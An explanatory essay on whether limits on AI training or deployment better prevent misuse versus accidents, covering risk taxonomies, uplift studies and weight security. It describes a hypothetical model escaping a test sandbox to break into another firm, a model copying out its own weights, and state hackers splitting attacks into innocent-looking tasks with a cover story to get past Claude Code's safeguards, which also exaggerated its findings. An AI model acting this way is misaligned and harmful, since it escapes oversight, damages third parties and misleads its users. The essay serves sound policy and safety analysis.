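# Restricting AI deployment or restricting AI training: which addresses misuse and which addresses accidents

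## What are misuse, accident, training and deployment?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that regulate them, can restrict a powerful model's training or its deployment. Training is the computation that produces the model's abilities, and deployment is making the model available to people outside the company that built it. Which restriction makes sense depends on the harm they want to prevent. Writers on AI risk usually divide the harms into misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do damage on purpose, and accidents, in which the system does damage that nobody involved intended. Limits on deployment mainly stop ordinary people from misusing a model, while limits on training can also prevent accidents, including those inside the company before deployment.

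### Two harms from one model

Suppose a company builds and sells a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and a customer uses it to find a way into a bank's payment system and empties several accounts. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and AI systems can find software flaws for them to exploit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on the scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs.

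The other harm happens before the company has sold the model to anyone. Its engineers test whether the model can break into a practice computer on a closed network. The model finds a gap in the network that the engineers had overlooked, gets out through it and breaks into another firm's computer. None of the engineers asked for or wanted this.

The robbery is misuse, which *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". The paper excludes accidents and incompetent use because neither is intended to cause harm. It acknowledges that "harmful" is a value judgement and considers only cases that large parts of society would see as harmful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a narrower definition, which counts only what a user does against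 the developer's intent. It is unclear whether that definition covers a company that uses its own model to attack a rival. The wider definition is better for comparing restrictions because it includes misuse by insiders, which limits on outside access do not prevent.

The break-in is an accident. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes accident risks as harms that arise when AI systems behave in unintended ways. Its standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Shah and colleagues divide these harms into misalignment, which the system causes knowingly and against the developer's intent, and mistakes, which the system causes without knowing that harm will follow.

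A reason for a harmful output counts as "known" here if the system could in principle predict it, even if the model cannot put it into words and researchers can find it only by training a second program to read the model's internal activity. If the model in the test had information from which it could tell that the other firm's machine lay outside the exercise, its attack was misalignment. The attack was a mistake if the engineers had mislabelled the network, so that nothing available to the model marked the boundary. Both are accidents in the ordinary sense, and "accident" covers both from here on. Shah and colleagues think mistakes are much less likely than misalignment to cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering already deals with most of them, so much of the worry about catastrophic accidents is about misalignment.

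Reducing misalignment can also increase the risk of misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for making a model do what people want plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A perfectly obedient flaw-finder would never have left the test network on its own, but it would also do what the bank robber asked. The paper adds that some approaches to alignment could, in principle, avoid raising that risk.

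### The stages of a model's life

The developer begins training by feeding the model enormous quantities of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers that make it up, until it predicts well what comes next. At this point, hardly anyone except the engineers running the training can use the model, and it does nothing but produce predictions for a program to score. The weights are already worth stealing, though, because anyone with a copy can run the model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, notes this risk in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A company can end the risk from outside users by taking a model off its public service, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist.

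Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a flaw in one, and the developer's software adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Many of these tasks need tools, so the model runs commands on real computers inside a sandbox, which is supposed to isolate them from everything else. The model still has no customers, but it is already taking actions, and how far those actions can reach depends on how well the engineers sealed the sandbox. This part of training has become more important. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on the same international review, describes improvements in ability as coming increasingly from refinement after the first training on data.

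During evaluation, the developer's staff, and sometimes outside specialists, measure what the model can do. Shah and colleagues describe tests for dangerous abilities that start with no safeguards in place, to learn whether the model could do severe harm at all. Testing a model that finds software flaws means giving it tools and something to attack. Evaluation has no fixed place in the order, so developers can test a half-trained model or one that their colleagues have been using for weeks. This is why METR asks for tests of dangerous abilities before internal use becomes widespread.

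Internal deployment is use of the model by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the company releases it. Employees may have it write code, run experiments or help build its successor. It can then act on the company's software and computers, and possibly on the training of later models. The public has no access and may not know the model exists.

In a limited release, the company gives only selected customers access to the model. It usually does this through structured access, a controlled service that keeps the model's weights on the company's computers and can offer different abilities to different users. A bank's security team might be able to use the model's full ability to find flaws, while the model refuses such requests from other customers. The model can act on any systems that customers connect to it.

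General release opens the service to anyone with an account. The users are now mostly strangers, perhaps millions of them, and together they connect the model to email, websites, company databases and many other systems. The company still runs the model, so it can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts or withdraw the service.

A company loses those powers if it releases the weights, because anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Anderljung and Hazell mention early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in which a user could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Models with downloadable weights are called open-weight models, and companies cannot recall the copies. Companies never release the weights of many models, but they release others straight after testing, without first offering them through a controlled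 service.

Access and reach therefore widen at different times. Only the company and a few invited testers have access until the first outside customer arrives, and then access grows very quickly. Reach, meaning what the model can act on, begins with reinforcement learning. The break-in required only reach, so it could happen before the model had any customers, but the robbery could not.

### Why each harm goes with a restriction

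A limit on deployment keeps the model from the public but changes nothing before release. The bank robber never gets an account, but the engineers still run their test and the model still gets out. A limit on training acts earlier. It determines whether a system with that skill is built at all and, if it is, the conditions under which it first acts, such as how tightly the sandbox must be sealed or what evidence of safety the company needs before the run begins. Such a limit can prevent the break-in. If it stops the model from being built, it also prevents the robbery, though the bank's own engineers lose a tool they could have used to repair their systems.

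PauseAI's *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* makes this claim most bluntly. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI development, divides the making of AI into hardware and algorithms, training runs, deployment and usage, and holds that risk is higher the later regulation begins. It argues that if a rule covers only deployment, dangerous training runs continue and accidents at AI laboratories can still happen. A rule on training runs would stop the dangerous model from being made, at least in laboratories that comply. The argument rests on the order of the stages, and the page does not measure how often accidents happen at each stage or how much a rule at any stage would reduce them.

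Shah and colleagues give a better reason for the pairing. They treat misalignment as a property of the model, which someone can assess, at least for given inputs, by examining the model. Assessing misuse risk requires knowing who has access to the model and what they could do with it. A change of customers can therefore change the misuse risk without altering the weights or any misalignment in them. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) makes the related point that a faulty brake line poses no risk to the public until the car is on the road, whereas public risk from advanced AI begins during development.

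The pairing has exceptions, because mistakes often depend on where a system is used, so limits on deployment also prevent some accidents. Shah and colleagues themselves recommend keeping AI out of settings with extreme stakes and releasing it in stages. Many measures also help against both risks. *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns*, a forum post about competition between AI companies, contrasts accidents with misuse, which access restrictions can control, but also lists auditing, licensing and control over computing power as useful for both. According to the post, the one real conflict is over speed. Someone who mainly fears that a less scrupulous rival will misuse powerful AI has a reason to build it first and release as little as possible. For someone who mainly fears accidents, that plan is close to the worst available, because it leaves little time to fix problems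 and keeps the dangerous stages running at full speed.

### The dispute over the categories

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted misuse and accident as categories but argued that they leave out a great deal, because they cover only the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They proposed also considering structural risk, which is harm that comes from the incentives and competition around AI rather than from one person's intent or one system's failure. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, so the railways helped to bring on the war even though they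 worked exactly as designed.

Their AI example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned it off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

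*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structural risk primarily as a perspective on any risk, including misuse and accidents, rather than as a third kind of harm. On this reading, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contributed to a particular harm. In the Uber case, they plainly contributed a lot. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the structural view inside the companies, arguing that an organisation can complete all its safety processes and still drift towards disaster, without negligence or malice, because the drift happens through those same processes.

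David Krueger, an AI researcher, wanted people to stop using "accident" and "misuse" as a pair. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argued that most of the risk of human extinction from AI is structural, "like climate change", and that neither word describes it. He thought "misuse" brings to mind a villain, even though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He objected to "accident" because it suggests something unforeseeable, whereas people would more likely see an obvious danger and accept it for a large personal benefit. "A known side-effect is not an accident", he wrote in the discussion that followed. He later added that he objected mainly to using the two words as a dichotomy.

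A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists the law's finer distinctions: intent, oblique intent (a side effect the person knew would follow), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect), negligence (a chance the person should have known about), and true accident (a side effect nobody could have expected the person to foresee). The break-in could fall into almost any of the categories below intent. If the engineers had watched an earlier model escape from the same network and ran the test anyway, they were reckless, and calling the break-in an accident would understate their fault.

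Several readers replied that the word "accident" does not excuse those responsible. One, writing as johnswentworth, said that engineers generally use it for a painfully obvious risk that nobody actually mitigated. Rohin Shah, later the DeepMind paper's lead author, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that excused everyone, since it implies that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less so.

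Shah defended the word "accident" for technologies and products that a company deploys, but he agreed that in other situations it does convey a lack of blame. A break-in during a laboratory test is arguably one of those situations, so Krueger's complaint about the word applies most strongly to accidents before release, which limits on training are meant to address.

Other replies defended the distinction. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, found that newcomers assume an AI catastrophe must be caused deliberately, even after he has told them many times that he means an unintended one, and he wanted some way to mark the difference. But he agreed that the dichotomy fails for the largest risks. If two countries fight a war with advanced AI and humanity dies in the crossfire, the systems may have done what their makers asked, and it's possible that neither side was a bad actor. Rob Bensinger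 offered a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to use an AI system to become dictator and loses control of it, he would count that as an accident, because the person's goals make no difference once they can't get the system to pursue them.

The most practical reply came from a commenter called zeshen, who drew an analogy with guns. A killing on a film set, when someone mistakes a real gun for a prop, calls for better safety procedures. School shootings call for legislation and security, and the use of guns in war calls for better relations between states. zeshen argued that all of these have complicated causes and that it is often misleading to blame the guns, which are only the immediate cause, but that the categories still help in choosing a remedy. Krueger agreed that this might be useful in some very limited contexts, but objected that AI is not much like guns.

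The choice between restricting deployment and restricting training looks like one of those contexts. Assigning blame for the break-in requires knowing what the engineers foresaw, what pressure they were under and who put them under it. But to choose a restriction, one needs to know which missing step would have prevented the harm, and that does not depend on whether the engineers were unlucky or reckless. Shutting out customers would not have helped in either case, because there were none. Shah and colleagues likewise group risks by the measures that work against them, and they warn that real cases will mix categories. For instance, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the company, and defenders would then need measures against both misalignment and misuse.

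Krueger's objection still applies to the separate question of whether a restriction will stay in place after someone imposes it. Uber's car, for example, had an emergency brake, but the people responsible for the car switched it off.

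## Why does restricting deployment reduce misuse by ordinary people?

Restricting deployment reduces misuse by ordinary people because they depend on companies for access to frontier models. Almost nobody who uses such a model could build one, since training takes specialised chips, skilled engineers and a great deal of money. The bank robber in the earlier example can't make a program that finds flaws in payment systems, so he has to open an account with a company that has made one. If the company closes his account, or never sells the model, he has only the skills he had before. Restricting deployment works best against people with no money, expertise or laboratory of their own, because they have the fewest other ways to get the same help.

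Ordinary people matter here because the wish to do great harm and the skill to do it seldom occur together. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to commit any. Those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to make a lethal biological weapon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI will remove this protection. He warns, in a passage quoted in the article, that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He thinks there may be many such people and that sooner or later one of them would act. He also worries that AI could help experts do more damage, but restricting deployment does less to stop them because they keep their own skills when they lose access to a model.

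### The chain of steps to misuse

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain with three stages. First, a person acquires the abilities needed to do harm, some from AI and some from elsewhere. Second, the person uses them, and the harm reaches its victims by some route. Third, other people respond, for instance by prosecuting the culprit, compensating the victims or changing the rules. For example, someone who robs a bank using an AI that finds software flaws also needs somewhere to send the money. The harm reaches the bank's customers through the payment system, where the bank may be able to freeze a suspicious transfer. If it can't, the police can still look for the robber.

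Most controls on deployment act at the start of this chain. The bluntest is not to release the model at all. This takes the AI ability away from everyone outside the company, security engineers as well as robbers, so nobody has to tell them apart.

A company can instead limit access to people and organisations that it has vetted in advance and found to have a good reason to use the ability. To get the flaw-finder, the robber would have to pass himself off as a security professional.

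Identity checks are a weaker version of vetting, suited to a service open to the public. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers could adopt "Know Your Customer" procedures and check users against lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and organisations under US trade restrictions. A robber with no record would pass, but the company would know who he is, which would make him easier to find after the robbery and might deter him from attempting it.

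A model's refusals depend more on the request than on the person making it. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests, but harmful and harmless requests can be worded identically. A criminal and a professional protecting a certain network might both ask for the most effective way to hack it. Anderljung and Hazell similarly note that spear phishing messages, which criminals personalise to trick a particular victim, can look very much like marketing emails.

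Filters are separate programs that check the request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. They are often simple AI models themselves, according to the Centre for Future Generations article *AI governance challenges part 2*. Developers can sometimes base a filter on something easier to measure than a user's intent. In 2021, two researchers used a drug-discovery model to list more than 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Anderljung and Hazell propose offering such models only through a service that blocks any compound above a set level of toxicity. Scientists who need the blocked results, for example to develop countermeasures, could apply for approval.

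That case also shows a limit of the approach. The two researchers needed only public data, public software and a 2015 laptop, so people with their training could build such a model again. Anderljung and Hazell accept this but still favour the restriction, because they think it is worth reducing the number of people able to cause the harm.

Monitoring lets the company see what a user does over time. One question about a bank's payment system is ambiguous, but fifty questions about the same bank in a week are much less so. The company can then investigate the user or reduce his access, and its records can help the police. Banning his account ends his access. By then he may already have got part of what he wanted, but the ban can stop him from getting the rest.

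All these safeguards can be defeated. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute says it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, although the effort its experts needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

Apart from withholding the model, these controls are all parts of structured access, and a company can combine them. It might give everyone the same filtered service, or approve sensitive requests one at a time. It can also widen access for a user with a long record of legitimate work and narrow it for one whose requests look suspicious. Structured access fails once the weights are public, so *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell's summary of their paper, argues that developers should withhold the weights of some high-risk systems.

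Anderljung and Hazell would generally prefer to act later in the chain, where the people responding know more. A developer sees a question about hacking, while the police see what the person did with the answer. Later measures are sometimes enough. In 2019, a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student revealed that they were machine-written. Partly in response, the US government added tests to its public comment website to keep out automated submissions.

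A chemical attack could cause severe harm that is hard to contain, and punishing the attacker would come too late for the victims. Anderljung and Hazell therefore favour restricting a model's abilities when the potential harm is large, later measures are too weak, and the restriction can target misuse without blocking much else. But access to the model is only one thing an attacker needs. For toxins, they think controls outside AI, such as requiring chemical suppliers to screen their orders, probably matter more.

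### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple multiplication shows why the number of users matters so much:

expected serious misuses = users × share with harmful intent × chance that the model makes the difference

The chance in the last term is the probability that such a person succeeds with the model minus the probability that they would have succeeded without it. This difference is zero for anyone who would succeed either way or fail either way.

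Suppose that 10 million people can use a model, that one in a million of them would seriously try to do great harm in a given year, and that one in a hundred of those who try would succeed only because of the model. That gives ten dangerous users and 0.1 expected misuses a year, or one every ten years. If the company admits only 1,000 users and the other two numbers stay the same, the expected rate falls to one misuse every 100,000 years. The table varies the assumptions. All its numbers are invented, and only the comparisons between rows are meaningful.

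| Who has access | Users | Share with harmful intent | Chance the model makes the difference | Expected misuses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| Vetted users, otherwise the same | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.00001 |
| Public, with safeguards that stop nine in ten successes | 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Public, with a more capable model | 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
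| Vetted users, if dangerous people seek out places | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.001 |
| The same, if these people are also skilled and meet few refusals | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.05 |

The first two rows differ by a factor of 10,000, entirely because of the number of users. Nobody knows precisely what share of users have harmful intent, but the factor would stay the same if that share or the chance of success were a hundred times higher or lower, as long as each was equal in both groups. Safeguards that stop nine in ten successes are valuable, but in this example they reduce misuse far less than cutting the number of users to 1,000 does.

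The two groups probably wouldn't be equal, though. Good vetting should lower the share of dangerous people, but a restricted model may attract people who badly want what it can do, and those who get in will often be experts using a version with fewer refusals. In the last row, these effects cancel nearly all of the advantage, leaving the small group with half the risk of the public release. If one vetted user in 5,000 were dangerous, the advantage would be gone. So how much the restriction reduces risk depends on the quality of the vetting as well as the size of the group.

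We also can't tell from the ratio between the rows whether the restriction is worth having. If the model made the difference for only one in a million of those who tried, public release would lead to one misuse every 100,000 years, and the restriction would prevent very little. The chance of the model making the difference would also be small if people could easily get an equally capable one elsewhere. The value of the restriction therefore depends heavily on this last term, parts of which researchers have measured.

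### How much do models help novices?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence from a real laboratory, a randomised trial run in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Both groups could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions.

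The participants received goals but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials to request. The three core tasks, out of five, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus, which together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with LLMs, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without. This difference could easily be due to chance.

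The LLMs did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group that had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a moderate decrease in the chance of success and a considerable increase.

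For the three core tasks together, the same model gave an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, this interval means that the LLMs changed a novice's chance of success by roughly minus 2 to plus 9 percentage points. Nine successes among 153 people are too few for a more precise estimate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that, at the low rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

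Even a precise result would not have given the last term of the multiplication, because the participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or join the steps into one project, as a real attacker would. But an attacker might also have more than eight weeks and might be better at using the models. Four in ten of the participants with LLMs never uploaded an image to one, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

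The trial is also limited because it tested models from mid-2025, whose errors seem to explain part of the failure. Joe Torres, one of its authors, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks that they did with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think tank RAND. They focused on a design step in the DNA task that people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as passing, but many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones.

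By the new count, only 29 people began the practical work with a design that could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. That rate is much higher than one would expect if poor manual skill were the main obstacle. It may somewhat overstate novices' ability, since those who got the design right were perhaps more able, and nobody can know how the others would have done with a correct design. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and they think a new trial could find that models help more. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue more generally that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They consider inexperience a weak safeguard.

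The measured benefit of LLMs to novices is much larger when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with LLMs did better than experts without them. The study had only 57 participants and used models from 2025.

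The novices often did worse than the LLMs would have done alone. Hindustan Times reports that on a test of virology troubleshooting, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with LLMs 28%, and the latest LLMs by themselves 55% to 61%. The novices were evidently not getting all the help available, so practice could make them more capable even if the models stopped improving. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants also told Zhang and colleagues that they had little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm. These are self-reports, but they suggest that refusals in mid-2025 did little to lower the last term. If so, a company that wanted to reduce misuse would have had to rely more on limiting who could use the model.

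UK AISI asked non-experts to write step-by-step instructions for recovering a virus, a task that lies between answering questions and working in a laboratory. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who used only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", a common confusion of odds with probability. If 30% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 67% in the AI group, a little more than twice as many. The same article reports that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in AISI's internal studies. That seems to conflict with the result of the randomised trial, but the two are difficult to compare without details of the internal studies.

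AISI's cybersecurity figures are for models working alone, so they do not measure how much a novice gains. By late 2025, models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. One model had completed tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. The gap between what a model can do and what a novice can do with it is probably smaller in cybersecurity than in biology. A cyberattack does not require steady hands or sterile equipment, and if the model can carry out the attack itself, the user may only have to ask. The low success rates in the laboratory trial are therefore little evidence that the robber would fail at a cyberattack.

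A Forecasting Research Institute survey gives some idea of how much novices' laboratory skill matters to the overall danger. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the trial's results were known, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with LLMs would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The forecasters also gave a 0.3% chance that an accidental release or an attack would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

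After learning the results, the forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk in that case was 0.7%. By that estimate, a fivefold increase in the success rate would roughly double the risk, presumably because part of the risk comes from laboratory leaks and people who don't need AI, and because an attack takes more than laboratory skill. They expected a real repeat in 2026 to find only 7% succeeding with LLMs. Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis, published after that forecast, gives some reason to think it was too low.

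### How a developer argues that a release is safe enough

A company about to release a model can't wait for perfect estimates of all three terms. Shah and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind would argue that the risk of misuse is acceptable. Their method uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe.

The developer begins with threat modelling, which means describing realistic ways someone could cause severe harm with the model, including who that person might be and which of the model's abilities they would need. It then builds tests for those abilities and decides what score would be worrying. If the model scores below that level with no safeguards in place, the developer can make an "inability" case, arguing that the model can't help enough to cause severe harm and so needs no special safeguards against misuse. The last term in the multiplication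 is then close to zero, so the number of users hardly matters.

That argument depends on whether the tests predict what people can do in the real world. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that tests can exaggerate the danger, because models that did very well on written biology tests gave people modest help with laboratory work. But a developer might also underestimate what people will achieve once they have learned to use the model properly. The argument is also becoming harder to make. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

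For a model with dangerous abilities, Shah and colleagues propose a "red teamed" case. The developer adds safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and limits on who may use the sensitive abilities. A red team, made up of people acting as attackers, then tries to get past them. Because real attackers may put in far more effort, the developer gives the red team advantages, such as telling them exactly how the safeguards work or weakening the safeguards for the test. Shah and colleagues also want the red team to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups don't overlook the same things. If the red team can't get dangerous help, or can get it only with great difficulty, that result is the main evidence that the release is safe enough.

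Shah and colleagues say that red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that more research is needed to connect that difficulty to the overall risk. For example, if skilled testers need 40 hours to get past the safeguards, that may be plenty of protection when the users are 1,000 people whom the company has vetted. With 10 million users, the company would also have to know how many of them want to do serious harm and would spend 40 hours or more trying, which red teaming can't measure. Given the 40-hour result, the company could reasonably give vetted customers a less restricted version of the same model than it gives the public.

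Better trials would help with part of the problem, but they are slow. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by a member of the team behind the laboratory trial, recommends running one every six months. It also says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effects of AI outside the trials, and that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. A company that waited for the result before deciding on its safeguards would have been selling the model to the public for those six months.

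## Whose misuse does restricting deployment not stop?

Restricting deployment does not stop people who can get a model's abilities without becoming customers. Company insiders already have the model, thieves can copy its weights, and governments can demand access or train their own models. These groups are small, though often highly skilled. But almost anyone can wait for another developer to publish the weights of a comparable model, so the value of a deployment limit depends heavily on how long that takes.

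### Company insiders

Suppose an engineer who tests the flaw-finder decides to rob the bank himself. The company may have cancelled the release because of what the model can do to banks, but he still works with it every day. He may have the version without safeguards that the company uses for testing.

Secrecy can make an insider's misuse more effective. METR gives the example of image generators without the usual safeguards, which can produce extremely realistic pictures of any scene. People have less reason to suspect that a shocking photograph is fake if the company has told nobody that such a generator exists.

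In the multiplication from the previous section, the number of insiders is very small, but the chance that the model makes the difference is high. METR worries about employees who misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and about a few people deciding in secret how to use a very powerful one. This concentration of power is also one of the downsides of withholding models.

A company can reduce this risk by treating its staff somewhat like outside customers. It can log their requests, require a colleague's approval for sensitive work and give the unrestricted version only to people who need it. But monitoring works poorly against the people who run it or executives who order the misuse. The much stronger whistleblower protections that METR calls for seem more useful in those cases, because other employees may be the only people able to notice the misuse. A law that applied to a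 company only once it had an outside customer would require none of these measures before then.

### Thieves who copy the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights needs computers to run it but doesn't have to pay to train it. METR argued in January 2025 that training is much less reversible than public or internal use, because the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist. A company that ends public or internal use also ends the misuse that came with that use, but if it stops training, it still holds the weights it has already produced. It could delete every copy, but it would lose what it had spent on the model.

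Withheld models may be the ones most worth stealing, since a criminal can't get the same abilities by opening an account. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, another article from the Centre for Future Generations, describes two ways a company might end up with one. It might build a dangerous model on purpose, to improve its safety methods, or it might discover the danger only when it tests a model it had hoped to sell. In both cases the company would probably not release the model, but would still have it on its computers.

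A leak has the same result as a theft. In 2023, Meta made its Llama model available to researchers on request, and somebody leaked it online within a week, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The leak defeated Meta's attempt to limit deployment to people with a research purpose. Structured access would have been safer, because the researchers would have used the model without holding the weights.

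To prevent theft, a company has to protect every copy of the weights, including backups, half-trained versions and the copies on the machines that answer requests, because an attacker needs only one. The attacker may be a hacker, a spy or an employee with legitimate access, and METR adds that the model itself might try to copy its weights out of the company. Protection for a withheld model should last at least until people can get the same ability elsewhere, after which a theft adds much less to the danger. Thieves may also want the company's training methods, which could stay valuable for longer because they help in building the next model.

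Outsiders can't easily judge how well a company protects its model weights from theft. Publishing the details of a defence can help attackers, and METR accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. It asks companies to secure their weights before they develop more powerful models, and to let independent experts scrutinise their precautions. Without that scrutiny, the public has to take a company's word that a model it has withheld is also safe from theft.

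Restricting deployment does help against one kind of copying, called distillation, in which a rival developer collects a model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The rival doesn't need the weights, but it can't collect answers from a model it can't use. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) includes Anthropic's accusation that Chinese AI firms tried to extract and replicate the abilities of its Claude models.

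### Governments and their hackers

A government that restricts public deployment of a model can exempt its own agencies or order the company to give them access, so the restriction doesn't prevent misuse by the state that imposed it. A rich foreign government can buy chips and hire engineers to train its own model. It can also try to steal the weights, with more money and patience than most criminals have.

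State hackers also use ordinary commercial products. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

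The hackers had built a program that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also told the model that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences. In one typical stage, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

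The group's volume of activity eventually exposed it, and Anthropic banned its accounts over ten days as the company found them. Stricter vetting might have stopped the hackers sooner, since their cover story depended on nobody checking who employed them. The case shows that deployment controls can disrupt a state's operation, but it is less clear that they would have denied the group anything it needed.

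Anthropic's account suggests that the group was already skilled. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the program was the hardest part and that people did it. He estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its output.

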